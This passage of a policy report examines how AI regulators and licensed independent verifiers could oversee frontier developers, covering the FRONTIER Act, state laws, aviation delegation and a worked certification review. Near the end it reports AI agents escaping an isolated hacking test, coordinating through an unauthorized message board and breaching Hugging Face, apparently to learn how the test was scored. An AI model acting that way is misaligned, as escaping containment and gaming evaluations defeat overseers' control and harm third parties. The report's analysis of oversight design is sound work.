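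The Federal Reserve seems to be an exception. The Congressional Research Service reads a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, as upholding the Reserve governors' protection from removal, while the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) cautions that the court has not settled the constitutional issue. This disagreement hardly matters for a new AI agency, because the argument for exempting the Reserve rests on a tradition going back to the early national banks, and the agency would have no such history.

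Congress can still make a federal board harder for a president to control. It can require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members taking part in any decision, or more than a bare majority of votes. Suppose a five-member AI board has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to act. Those three could not make decisions alone, but if the president dismissed the other two and left their seats empty, the board could not act at all.

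If vacancies left the board unable to vote, the effect would depend on its powers. If developers needed its approval, they could not release any new models and would press the White House to fill the seats. If the board could only block releases, developers could release whatever they liked, and a president who opposed regulation could easily disable the board by leaving seats empty. A voting rule that protects a board with approval power could therefore leave a board that can only block releases powerless.

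A FINRA-style body would still have part of this problem. The dissent lists the SEC among the agencies whose members may have lost protection, so the president could probably replace the people overseeing the standards body. Private status may not protect the body's own leaders either. In a 2010 case about the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation Congress created to oversee auditors, the court refused to extend the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* to a new kind of agency. A standards body that enforced federal law could face a similar challenge.

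*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so California could still give its commissioners fixed terms and protection from dismissal if its own constitution allowed this. New York did not try to protect its office in this way. The office answers to a superintendent whom the governor appoints, so a governor who wanted fewer demands on developers could choose someone who shared that view.

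### Independence from the companies

The standards body would depend most on the companies it tests. Most of its money would probably come from them, and Hassabis expects it to write its first tests in consultation with them. It would develop its own secret tests, which developers could not train their models to pass, only later. Until then, a developer could know roughly what the examiners would ask, so a good result would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

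FINRA requires its public board members to outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a public member's conflicts of interest can change after appointment, a weakness in this rule that it calls "composition drift". A professor with no ties to any developer might join the board and two years later advise a fund that owns shares in one. The board would still formally have a public majority. A yearly check of each member's financial interests, with automatic removal for those who fail it, would address this better than a fixed number of public seats.

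The Council on Foreign Relations also recommends using different sources of money for different parts of the work. Neutral funders would pay for defining "safe", while developers could pay for shared testing equipment. This makes sense because paying for computers gives a company less influence over the result than paying the people who set the passing score. The separation would be harder to maintain in practice, since the same small group of experts would probably work on both.

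Access to the models matters as much as money. Developers currently give outsiders access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An evaluator that finds something embarrassing may therefore worry that it won't be invited back. New York's office does not depend on invitations, because the law requires developers to file with it. But it will receive only the developers' own documents unless it uses its regulations to ask for supporting evidence.

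Amodei and Hassabis lead companies that their proposals would regulate. Axios predicted that Amodei's essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. That motive is plausible, but it does not fully explain the plan, which would also let the government remove Anthropic's products from the market.

### How soon it could open, and who would work there

Even the simplest arrangement can take a long time to set up. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and its duties begin in January 2027, about a year and a half later, even though the new office could use an existing department's lawyers, payroll and billing system. A new commission would have to find members, premises and staff before it could write its first rule. The California measure addressed this by letting the state lend the commission up to $10 million, whereas the 2024 bill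 had left the Frontier Model Division to wait for an appropriation.

A federal agency with the power to block models would probably take longest to set up, because it needs an act of Congress, and in June Axios found nothing so ambitious under serious consideration in Washington. A voluntary standards body could open without a new statute. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of 2026, according to TechCentral. But the Council on Foreign Relations warns that if the early choices are poor, the body could have to be rebuilt after its first crisis of confidence. If it passed a model that later caused a disaster, developers might have to start again with a regulator that nobody trusted.

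The standards body's clearest advantage is in hiring the few people who can test frontier models, because a private organization can set its own salaries while most government offices must follow public pay scales. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, a team of 40 would cost $20 million a year. That is a modest expense for companies spending billions on AI but a very large one for a single office in a state department. It would be less unusual for the California commission, which the Legislative Analyst expected to cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

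New York's choice of department may help a little, because financial regulators know how to handle confidential records, question executives and detect a misleading account, all of which the office will need to do. They do not usually know how to test whether a model can help someone make a virus. If the office hired two or three people who do, it could recognize a weak report and ask for better evidence, but it could not repeat a developer's tests on its own.

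### The federal plans since October

On October 4, 2026, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", named for his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its other leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

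The Force is an advisory task force with 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and advise on the federal government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its report should arrive around February 1, 2027. It will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and suggest ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities.

Its membership gives the FINRA-style plan a reasonable chance of being considered. Bessent helped develop the plan, and Clayton chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. But the phrase "existing authorities" is evidence against a new regulator, and so are Clayton's views. He has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already address AI's harms, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

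Clayton and Amodei both compare AI with aviation. Amodei wants to copy the FAA's power to keep an unsafe product from the public, while Clayton said the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time" and should do the same for AI. An office responsible for both promotion and safety would have a reason to go easy on a developer whenever safety requirements might slow the industry. The Force's charter already combines addressing threats with preventing overregulation.

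### State offices and federal preemption

A federal body has some advantages that no state can match. Hassabis wants his standards body to work with the national laboratories on national security tests, whose findings may need to be classified. A state office that receives written summaries can't check a claim about nuclear weapons against secret information. However, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. The state office would be a less tempting target.

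The RAISE Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. This gives the state wide influence, because few developers would give up such a large market. California's commission would regulate companies with substantial research in the state, which gives it less influence because companies could move that research. Moving a laboratory to Nevada would be expensive, but it would cost less than a fine of 20 percent of California revenue. The Legislative Analyst acknowledged that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response to regulation, though it considered the effect uncertain.

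Federal law can also override, or preempt, state law. In 2025, President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws with an executive order that put states' federal broadband money at risk, Government Technology reports. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act despite the order, and the act stays in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

If the three-year bar in the draft Great American AI Act covered the RAISE Act, New York's office could no longer require filings or collect the payments that fund it. Its engineers would probably leave within months. When the bar expired, the state would still have its law but would have to rebuild the office. Rep. Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would do much less damage, because stricter state laws would remain in force alongside the new federal duties.

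New York's office can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of certain state reports, provided that the developer gives notice. A company could then prepare one incident report for both governments, which would answer much of the industry's complaint about duplication. New York would still have an office if federal enforcement weakened. However, a developer can't claim the benefit until the office has decided that the federal rule is good enough.

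## Who examines the model: officials or licensed private verifiers

New York's AI office will receive documents from developers, but its stated duties don't require anyone to inspect test logs or question engineers. A legislature that wants these checks can have government staff do them, or it can license private organizations and require developers to use them. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, takes the second approach. Several states also rely on private examiners, though not all require developers to use one.

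### Public or private examiners

Government examiners don't depend on developers for repeat business, and federal examiners can use secret information. Two federal proposals would rely on officials. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have a Department of Energy program test models. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only a framework, would require testing of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. Federal inspectors could also order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

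If officials examine the models, finding people with the right skills who will accept a government job will be much harder than paying them. If six developers each release four major models a year, and each model takes six specialists six weeks to examine, the work would take 864 person-weeks a year, or about 20 full-time staff. At $500,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year.

Supporters of private verification mostly argue that it can keep pace with AI. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It proposes a market in which verifiers compete and improve their own methods, and the government can revoke the license of any whose work proves poor. In a 2025 Fathom survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 56 percent of Americans said they would entrust AI guardrails to "independent subject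 matter experts". This is weak support for private verifiers in particular, because an expert employed by the government could also fit that description.

Competition could also make verification less rigorous, a drawback that Fathom's case leaves out. Developers would choose their own verifiers, and they have at least as much reason to choose a quick and lenient one as a skilled one. Whether competition improves the work therefore depends on how strictly the government licenses verifiers and checks them afterwards.

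### The two examinations in the FRONTIER Act

The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Financial test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; register every year; hire an auditor every year |
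| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

Each year, the auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier safety, but doesn't need a government license.

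An IVO has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Under this standard, a company can get a model passed by raising its estimate of the benefits, without making the model safer. For example, a model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a one-in-40 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm fails, because the expected harm is $25 billion. If the company persuades its IVO that the benefits are worth $30 billion, the same model passes. The bill doesn't define whose benefits count, and a team of virologists and security engineers is poorly placed to challenge a sales forecast. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would be easier to apply, although evaluators would still have trouble estimating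 that probability.

The bill gives IVOs good access. A developer must provide unredacted records and access to its staff and systems on request, and its security rules must be "narrowly tailored". The developer could restrict the yearly auditor more heavily, for instance by making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes. An IVO also sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft that officials never see. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO has seven days to report the change.

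IVOs would also examine the risks from models that a company uses internally. When the bill was introduced, OpenAI had just disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. In the announcement from Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, cited a system that had escaped its developer's testing environment as a reason for the bill. Rep. Ted Lieu's rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. An examiner who sees only released products could miss such a model.

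### Granting and revoking licenses

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods current and follow up on weaknesses. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find the applicant independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

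The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if, for example, its plan was misleading, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This exception is fair, but it gives an IVO a reason to report every weakness it can think of, and the important recommendations would be easy to overlook in a long report.

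Fathom expects verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but catastrophes are too rare to provide that accountability quickly. If a careless IVO had five clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe in any year, it would operate for 20 years on average before the first one. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic losses unless a victim proves willful misconduct, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Some protection is reasonable, since few organizations would accept work that could bring a billion-dollar claim for one mistake. But because neither the market nor the courts would quickly penalize a careless verifier, someone has to check the verifiers' work before anything goes wrong.

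The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This is probably the most useful supervisory power in the bill, especially if a different IVO does the work without knowing the first result. The bill does not require these checks. A rule that a second team must repeat one in ten assessments, chosen at random, would give every IVO a reason to be careful with all of them.

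The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, would report to Congress every year on the IVO market. It would count the licensed IVOs, assess their capacity and independence, look for barriers to entry and recommend changes. The first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might still be few licensed IVOs.

If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late August. If the first IVO then received its license in February 2028, very large developers would have until February 2029 to retain one, and the first assessments might not arrive until that August, almost two and a half years after enactment. The one-year period would begin for every very large developer when the first IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement" received a license, even if that IVO could take only one client. The duty to retain an IVO would never take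 effect if no applicant qualified for a license.

### From the June draft to the November revisions

The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft. The draft required every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model, but put heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue. A licensed IVO would have checked both whether these large developers complied and whether their precautions were adequate. The July bill splits these two checks between different examiners and requires the second only for much larger companies. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed an IVO under the June draft, but would need only an auditor under the July bill.

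The July bill also moved licensing to a new Under Secretary. The draft had given the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Department of Commerce office that would also have evaluated AI systems itself. Rep. Trahan's office listed $100 million a year in authorized funding for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and special authority to pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. The July bill's official summary lists neither for the Under Secretary, and the bill's registration fee would cover only the cost of registration. The Under Secretary would also have no general duty to test models.

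This looks like a step backward, because an official who has never tried to extract dangerous help from a model will struggle to judge whether an applicant's method for doing so is adequate. With $100 million a year, CAISI could have employed ten times as many examiners as the 20 in the earlier example. But that figure was an authorization, and Congress might have appropriated much less.

The July bill's summary also omits the draft's whistleblower protection. Under the draft, workers who suffered retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law could have recovered their jobs and twice their lost pay. That protection would have helped examiners, because a verifier can ask for a test log only if it knows or suspects that the log exists.

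The July bill would restrict state law less than the draft would have. The draft's three-year bar covered all state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that this included California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers only in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

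LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action after the bill went to two House committees on July 23. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By late November, the bill was instead heading for a rewrite. Trahan's November 19 outline would preserve stronger state laws, expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Department of Commerce and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

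Correction orders would fill a gap in the bill. Under the July text, a developer must describe how it will respond to its IVO's recommendations, and the IVO must give an opinion on the response. But the bill does not directly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, and the government can suspend a model only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom asked for earlier powers of this kind the day the bill was introduced.

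The revised bill's text had not appeared by the end of November, and Lieu was drafting his own testing and auditing bill. Democrats will control both chambers from January. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety legislation, but warns that divided government makes the legislation's scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

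### State laws on private examiners

Illinois has gone furthest, because SB 315 will require yearly audits by outside professionals from 2028. Broadband Breakfast describes these as audits of compliance with the law's safeguards, so they resemble the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit more than its IVO assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating the law, which makes it more likely that they can comply but is also a reason to look closely at how strict the audits are.

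Under SB 813, California's voluntary scheme, the Government Operations Agency can designate organizations as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. According to Kalkar and colleagues, would-be IVOs must obtain the designation by 2028, but no developer has to use one. California will at least know who is selling audits through the auditor registry under AB 1405.

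A voluntary scheme will tend to attract the developers that need it least. A company that expects a good result has a reason to pay for an assessment, while one that doubts its safeguards can decline. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, two or three refusals could make declining seem normal. In a market with hundreds of sellers, customers might instead become suspicious of the few without a favorable report.

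In Connecticut's pilot, up to five independent verification organizations will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets each applicant propose its own methods. Shared standards make results easier to compare, but a poor standard would affect every verifier. Five is a sensible number for a pilot if the state has several of them assess the same system. If their conclusions differ widely, the state will learn that the methods may be unreliable before it makes anyone depend on them.

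Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia has asked its Technology and Science Commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful, and Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary license.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some developers have begun to admit outside examiners without a law requiring it. In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before deployment. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

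Embedding evaluators in AI companies could solve some of the problems that outside testers face. An embedded evaluator can notice that a team has abandoned an awkward test, or ask an engineer why a result changed, while an outside tester who receives a finished file two weeks before release may never find out. Embedded evaluators can also follow a model through training and internal use, when some of the worst risks may arise.

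But access still depends on the developer, as it does for outside testers. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. They also fear that embedding evaluators will normalize companies setting the terms of their own evaluation. A law could keep evaluators inside the laboratory but let an outside body choose them and forbid the developer to end their appointments. Evaluators would still mix with the staff whose work they examine, so it would be wise to limit the length of each posting.

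### Delegation in aviation

American aircraft certification has relied on private examiners for decades. The FAA issues the certificate for a new airliner design, but its staff don't check every part. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's own employees examine much of the design and make findings on the agency's behalf. The company pays and manages these employees. The FAA decides what to delegate and can take work back.

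Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed the weaknesses of this system. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a wrong reading. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities that the FAA had convened reported that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

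The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further in its final report of September 2020, finding that Boeing had not told the FAA about a test pilot's performance in a 2012 simulator session. The pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of this. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

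The committee also found that FAA managers had in some cases overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing, so its findings don't support simply replacing private examiners with officials. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary had been less critical in January 2020, judging the delegation system effective and recommending improvements.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals whom a manufacturer selects for certification work and assign its own safety advisers to them. Managers who interfere with those individuals face civil penalties. For the most critical design features of an airliner, the agency must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the finding of compliance.

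An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's authorized employees, because it would not belong to the company it examined. But AI is less suited to delegation than aircraft certification is. Aircraft examiners work from detailed technical rules and decades of accident investigations, and even they missed the danger of MCAS. IVOs would propose their own methods in a field with few agreed standards. An AI regulator therefore needs the expertise that the FAA lacked, and it should keep the newest and least understood risks for its own staff. It should also give individual examiners a protected way to contact officials directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVO reports go straight to the government, but a manager could remove a junior evaluator's finding before the report is sent.

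### What to check before granting a license

A licensing body should assess the people who would do an applicant's testing, as well as the applicant's reputation. A firm known for security testing may employ nobody who can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. The FRONTIER Act would make applicants describe the qualifications of their staff and subcontractors, but a practical test would reveal more. The government could prepare models with hidden dangerous behavior and ask each applicant to find it. An applicant that found all of 30 planted faults could still be missing up to about 10 percent of similar faults, at 95 percent confidence, and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

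It is harder to establish that assessment methods are valid. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the bills acknowledge the lack of standards for AI and for verifiers, and rely on existing state, federal and international guidance. An Under Secretary who must find every element of a plan "adequate" would have no settled standard for deciding. One solution is to license each verifier only for the risks it has shown it can assess. An organization might qualify to assess cyberattack risks but not biological weapons risks, and would then have to bring in a specialist for the risks its license doesn't cover.

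A license should also require verifiers to state precisely what each finding covers. Kalkar and colleagues want them to record the exact version and components of a system, its permitted and excluded uses, its users, the data and tools that affect it, the controls in place and anything left out of the review. An updated model needs a new examination, and a finding about one setting should not automatically apply to another. If an IVO tests a model that can only answer questions, and a month later the developer lets it run programs on customers' computers, the earlier finding on cyberattacks would no longer be of much use.

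The paper's proposal would attach each finding to a defined service or decision process, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have IVOs examine a company's framework, governance and precautions as a whole. The paper's approach is probably right for everyday harms, because the same model can draft emails harmlessly and screen job applicants unfairly. The case for the bill's approach is stronger for catastrophic risks, because a company might lose control of a model before it had any customers, and only a review of the company would cover that. But readers could mistake a favorable report on the company for a favorable report on each of its models, so the IVO should list the models it actually tested.

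Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers to decide which risks justify intervention, since a verifier with that power could substitute its own ideology for their judgment. The FRONTIER Act would only partly do this. Congress would define the catastrophic risks, but each IVO would weigh them against the benefits. Two licensed verifiers could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable, and the developer could hire the more lenient one.

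The bill would require IVOs to report their funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Self-audits are cheap but easy to do badly, so the licensing body should verify some of them. It should also ask about work outside the assessment. A consulting firm might earn $2 million from examining a developer and $50 million from installing that developer's products for other clients. No payment would depend on the audit result, but the firm would have a strong reason not to upset the developer. The way verifiers are paid creates a separate conflict, and changing it requires more than a licensing rule.

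Security needs more attention than the bill gives it. An IVO with access to several developers' unredacted records would be a valuable target for spies, and attackers could learn from a leaked test report how to defeat a safeguard. The bill calls for a secure way to submit reports and binds subcontractors to confidentiality, but the findings required for a license don't cover the security of the applicant's own systems. The Under Secretary could add this by regulation. A simple rule would require verifiers to leave the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as long as they could work there freely and take notes.

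### Too few verifiers

All these checks would shrink a pool of qualified people that is already small and closely connected to the developers. Barring anyone who had worked for a developer in the past three years would improve independence, but it would also exclude many of those who know how frontier models work. Licensing could attract new entrants by creating steady demand, as Fathom hopes. In the first few years, though, private verifiers, government offices and developers would compete for the same experts, and developers can usually pay the most.

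Dividing the experts among competing firms makes the shortage worse. If the work requires specialists in biology, cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and loss of control, four firms with two people in each field need 32 specialists, while one organization might manage with 12. The FRONTIER Act eases the shortage by letting an IVO subcontract work while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. But if all four firms hire the same biology laboratory, their biology assessments are no longer independent of one another, and a mistake in the laboratory's method could affect every assessment in the country.

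The shortage is a better reason to start small than to leave the work to developers. The FRONTIER Act's financial thresholds already limit IVO assessments to a few companies. A government could first license verifiers only for the risks with the most developed tests, then extend the requirement as capacity grew. It could also combine public and private examiners. In a survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated a mix of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as favorably as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

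In such a mix, private teams might carry out the routine assessments while a dozen government specialists test license applicants, repeat a sample of the assessments and examine the newest dangers themselves. A dozen people could not review every model, but they could recognize a poor assessment, and a government needs at least that ability before it licenses others to do the work.

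## Reviewing a certification, from filing to enforcement

Specialists can recognize a poor assessment only if they have time to read it and the right to ask questions about it. California's 2024 bill would have required the Frontier Model Division to review certifications every year, but gave it little guidance on how. A full review has seven steps: register the developer, check that the filing is complete, match claims to evidence, repeat some tests, question staff and inspect records, issue a finding, and refer the case, order a remedy or hear an appeal.

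We can illustrate the process with the company from the earlier example, here called Larkfield, which has $3 billion in yearly revenue and made 2,000 failed attempts to get its model to help with a virus. In one year, Larkfield releases models on February 10, June 15 and October 20, and its yearly certification is due on March 31.

### Registration and the first check

The office uses registration to identify which companies should be filing. Under the U.S. House bill, the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to list its offices, its contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. Operating a frontier model without registering would cost $10,000 a day, ten times New York's rate.

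Companies that never register are the most likely to cause trouble at this stage. A company may not register because a subsidiary trained the model, or because it left later fine-tuning out of its count of computing operations. The office won't find such a company in its own files, so someone should regularly compare the register with product announcements and large computing contracts.

When Larkfield's certification arrives, a reviewer checks that it covers every model released since the last filing, identifies the exact version of each, addresses every required topic, explains any redactions and carries the right signature. If a developer redacts a report before publishing it, the FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to send officials an unredacted copy. Checking for completeness takes a few hours, and a busy office may be tempted to stop there. If nearly every filing passes and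 the office sends developers few questions, it is probably checking only for completeness.

### Matching claims to evidence

The reviewer next breaks the certification into separate claims and asks for the evidence behind each one.

| Larkfield's claim | Evidence to request | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 attempts to get help with a virus failed | Complete logs with dates, model version and scoring instructions | The attempts stop before the final version, or hundreds are near-copies |
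| The filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests | The test requests and an account of how staff chose them | Engineers used the same requests to train the filter |
| Only 40 employees can copy the model's weights | Access records and results of a staged break-in | Former employees' accounts still work |
| Managers followed the safety framework before release | Dated minutes and approvals | Managers signed after the launch |

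How the law states a developer's duty affects how hard the evidence is to judge. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a required testing protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date sooner and can encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers comply, and adding rules as knowledge improves. It assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them.

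That assumption seems reasonable for a new office, but a company can more easily contest a finding based on a principle, so reviewers should write down their reasons as they go. A few duties are ready to become rules now, including testing the version that the company releases. Larkfield would have broken that rule, since its logs show that the 2,000 attempts ended on February 1, and its engineers changed the model on February 6, four days before the launch.

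### Repeating tests and questioning staff

A small staff has to choose which claims to check in depth. If Larkfield's filing contains 60 checkable claims and six are wrong, a random sample of ten has a 68 percent chance of including at least one wrong claim. Reviewers should pick some claims where an error would be dangerous and draw the rest of the sample at random, so that the company can't predict which claims they will check.

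The virus claim belongs in the dangerous group, and the reviewers repeat 200 of the attempts on the released version. A single success would not prove that Larkfield had misreported its results, because 2,000 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.15 percent. At that rate, 200 attempts have a one-in-four chance of producing at least one success. Three or more successes would occur in fewer than one in 200 such checks, so they would give the reviewers good reason to suspect that the model or the test had changed.

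Interviews can reveal tests that are missing from the file. Reviewers should speak separately to the engineer who ran the tests and the executive who signed the certification, then compare their answers with the records. Warning signs include gaps in the numbering of test runs and internal messages about results missing from the logs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for government approval of frontier models, recommends stronger whistleblower protections, which would help staff speak more freely.

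Suppose a Larkfield engineer mentions that a contractor made another 300 attempts and twice got useful but incomplete advice. The company left these results out because nobody had agreed how to score a partial answer. It may have acted in good faith, but its statement that every attempt failed depends on a scoring decision that the certification did not mention.

### Four findings and an appeal

The office can then issue one of four findings:

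- **Accepted:** the evidence supports the claims that reviewers checked.
- **Accepted with corrections:** the filing contains errors that don't change its main conclusions, and the developer must fix them by a set date.
- **Deficient:** the evidence contradicts an important claim, or the developer has not met a legal duty.
- **Insufficient evidence:** reviewers can neither confirm nor reject an important claim.

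The office should list the claims it did not check, because accepting a filing does not mean the government has found the model safe.

Without the "insufficient evidence" option, reviewers would have to pass claims they could not disprove. But a developer might prefer a finding of "insufficient evidence" to one of "deficient" and supply as little as possible. A deadline would help. If Larkfield could produce the missing logs but hasn't done so within 30 days, the finding becomes "deficient". If scientists have no reliable test for the risk, a deadline can't produce the evidence, so the office should record the gap and ask the developer to justify leaving the capability switched on.

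Larkfield receives a finding of insufficient evidence on the virus claim. It repeats all 2,000 attempts on the released version, scores partial answers separately and reports four partial answers. On May 20 the office accepts the certification with corrections. By then the public has been using the model for 99 days, and the next model is due in less than four weeks.

If Larkfield disagreed, it could ask an official who had not worked on the file to reconsider, and then go to court. Companies can use appeals to delay, for instance by holding back evidence until later. The office can discourage this by refusing late evidence unless the company explains why it was not available earlier. Under a similar rule in the FRONTIER Act, once the Secretary of Commerce has refused to lift an emergency order, the Secretary may summarily reject another request that rests on no new facts.

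### How often to review

In Epoch AI's 2026 data on the most capable models, the median leader stays at the top for about seven weeks, so the lead changes about seven times a year. The table gives the days from each of Larkfield's releases to its next filing under four schedules. The last column counts from August 1, when Larkfield's staff start using the October model internally.

| Filing schedule | February model | June model | October model | October model, from internal use |
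|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly (March 31) | 49 | 289 | 162 | 242 |
| Every six months | 49 | 107 | 162 | 60 |
| Quarterly | 49 | 15 | 72 | 60 |
| At each release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Under a yearly schedule, the lead would change about six times while the June model waited. An overtaken model may still be unsafe, but by then the office would be spending its time on old technology while newer models went unreviewed. Six-monthly filing would not help with the October release. Even with quarterly filing, a model released on a random date would wait about six and a half weeks on average, nearly as long as the typical leader stays in front.

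Filing at each release removes the wait, but it requires a definition of a release. The FRONTIER Act would also count a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. A company could avoid the duty by splitting one large update into many small ones, so the rule should count changes cumulatively. Reviewers might also notice a long list of minor versions alongside a large jump in ability.

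Kalkar and colleagues recommend using incident reports and evidence from real-world use to keep verification current between reviews. The FRONTIER Act combines reports at each release with yearly audits and assessments every six months. Large developers would normally also send officials a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The bill would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to review those summaries and developers' incident reports, but not the reports published with new models.

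An office with few staff would probably do best with a short filing for each important event and one full review a year. The filing would cover what had changed, while the yearly review would examine security, management and record-keeping, which change more slowly. Important events should include the start of internal use, because an unreleased model can also cause harm.

### The Hugging Face breach

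OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a supposedly isolated test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

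The model was unreleased, so a review tied to public release would have missed the breach. A quarterly filing at the end of September would have arrived 11 weeks after the attack. A rule based on internal use would have let reviewers ask beforehand how OpenAI had isolated the test and whether anyone had tried to break out of the isolation.

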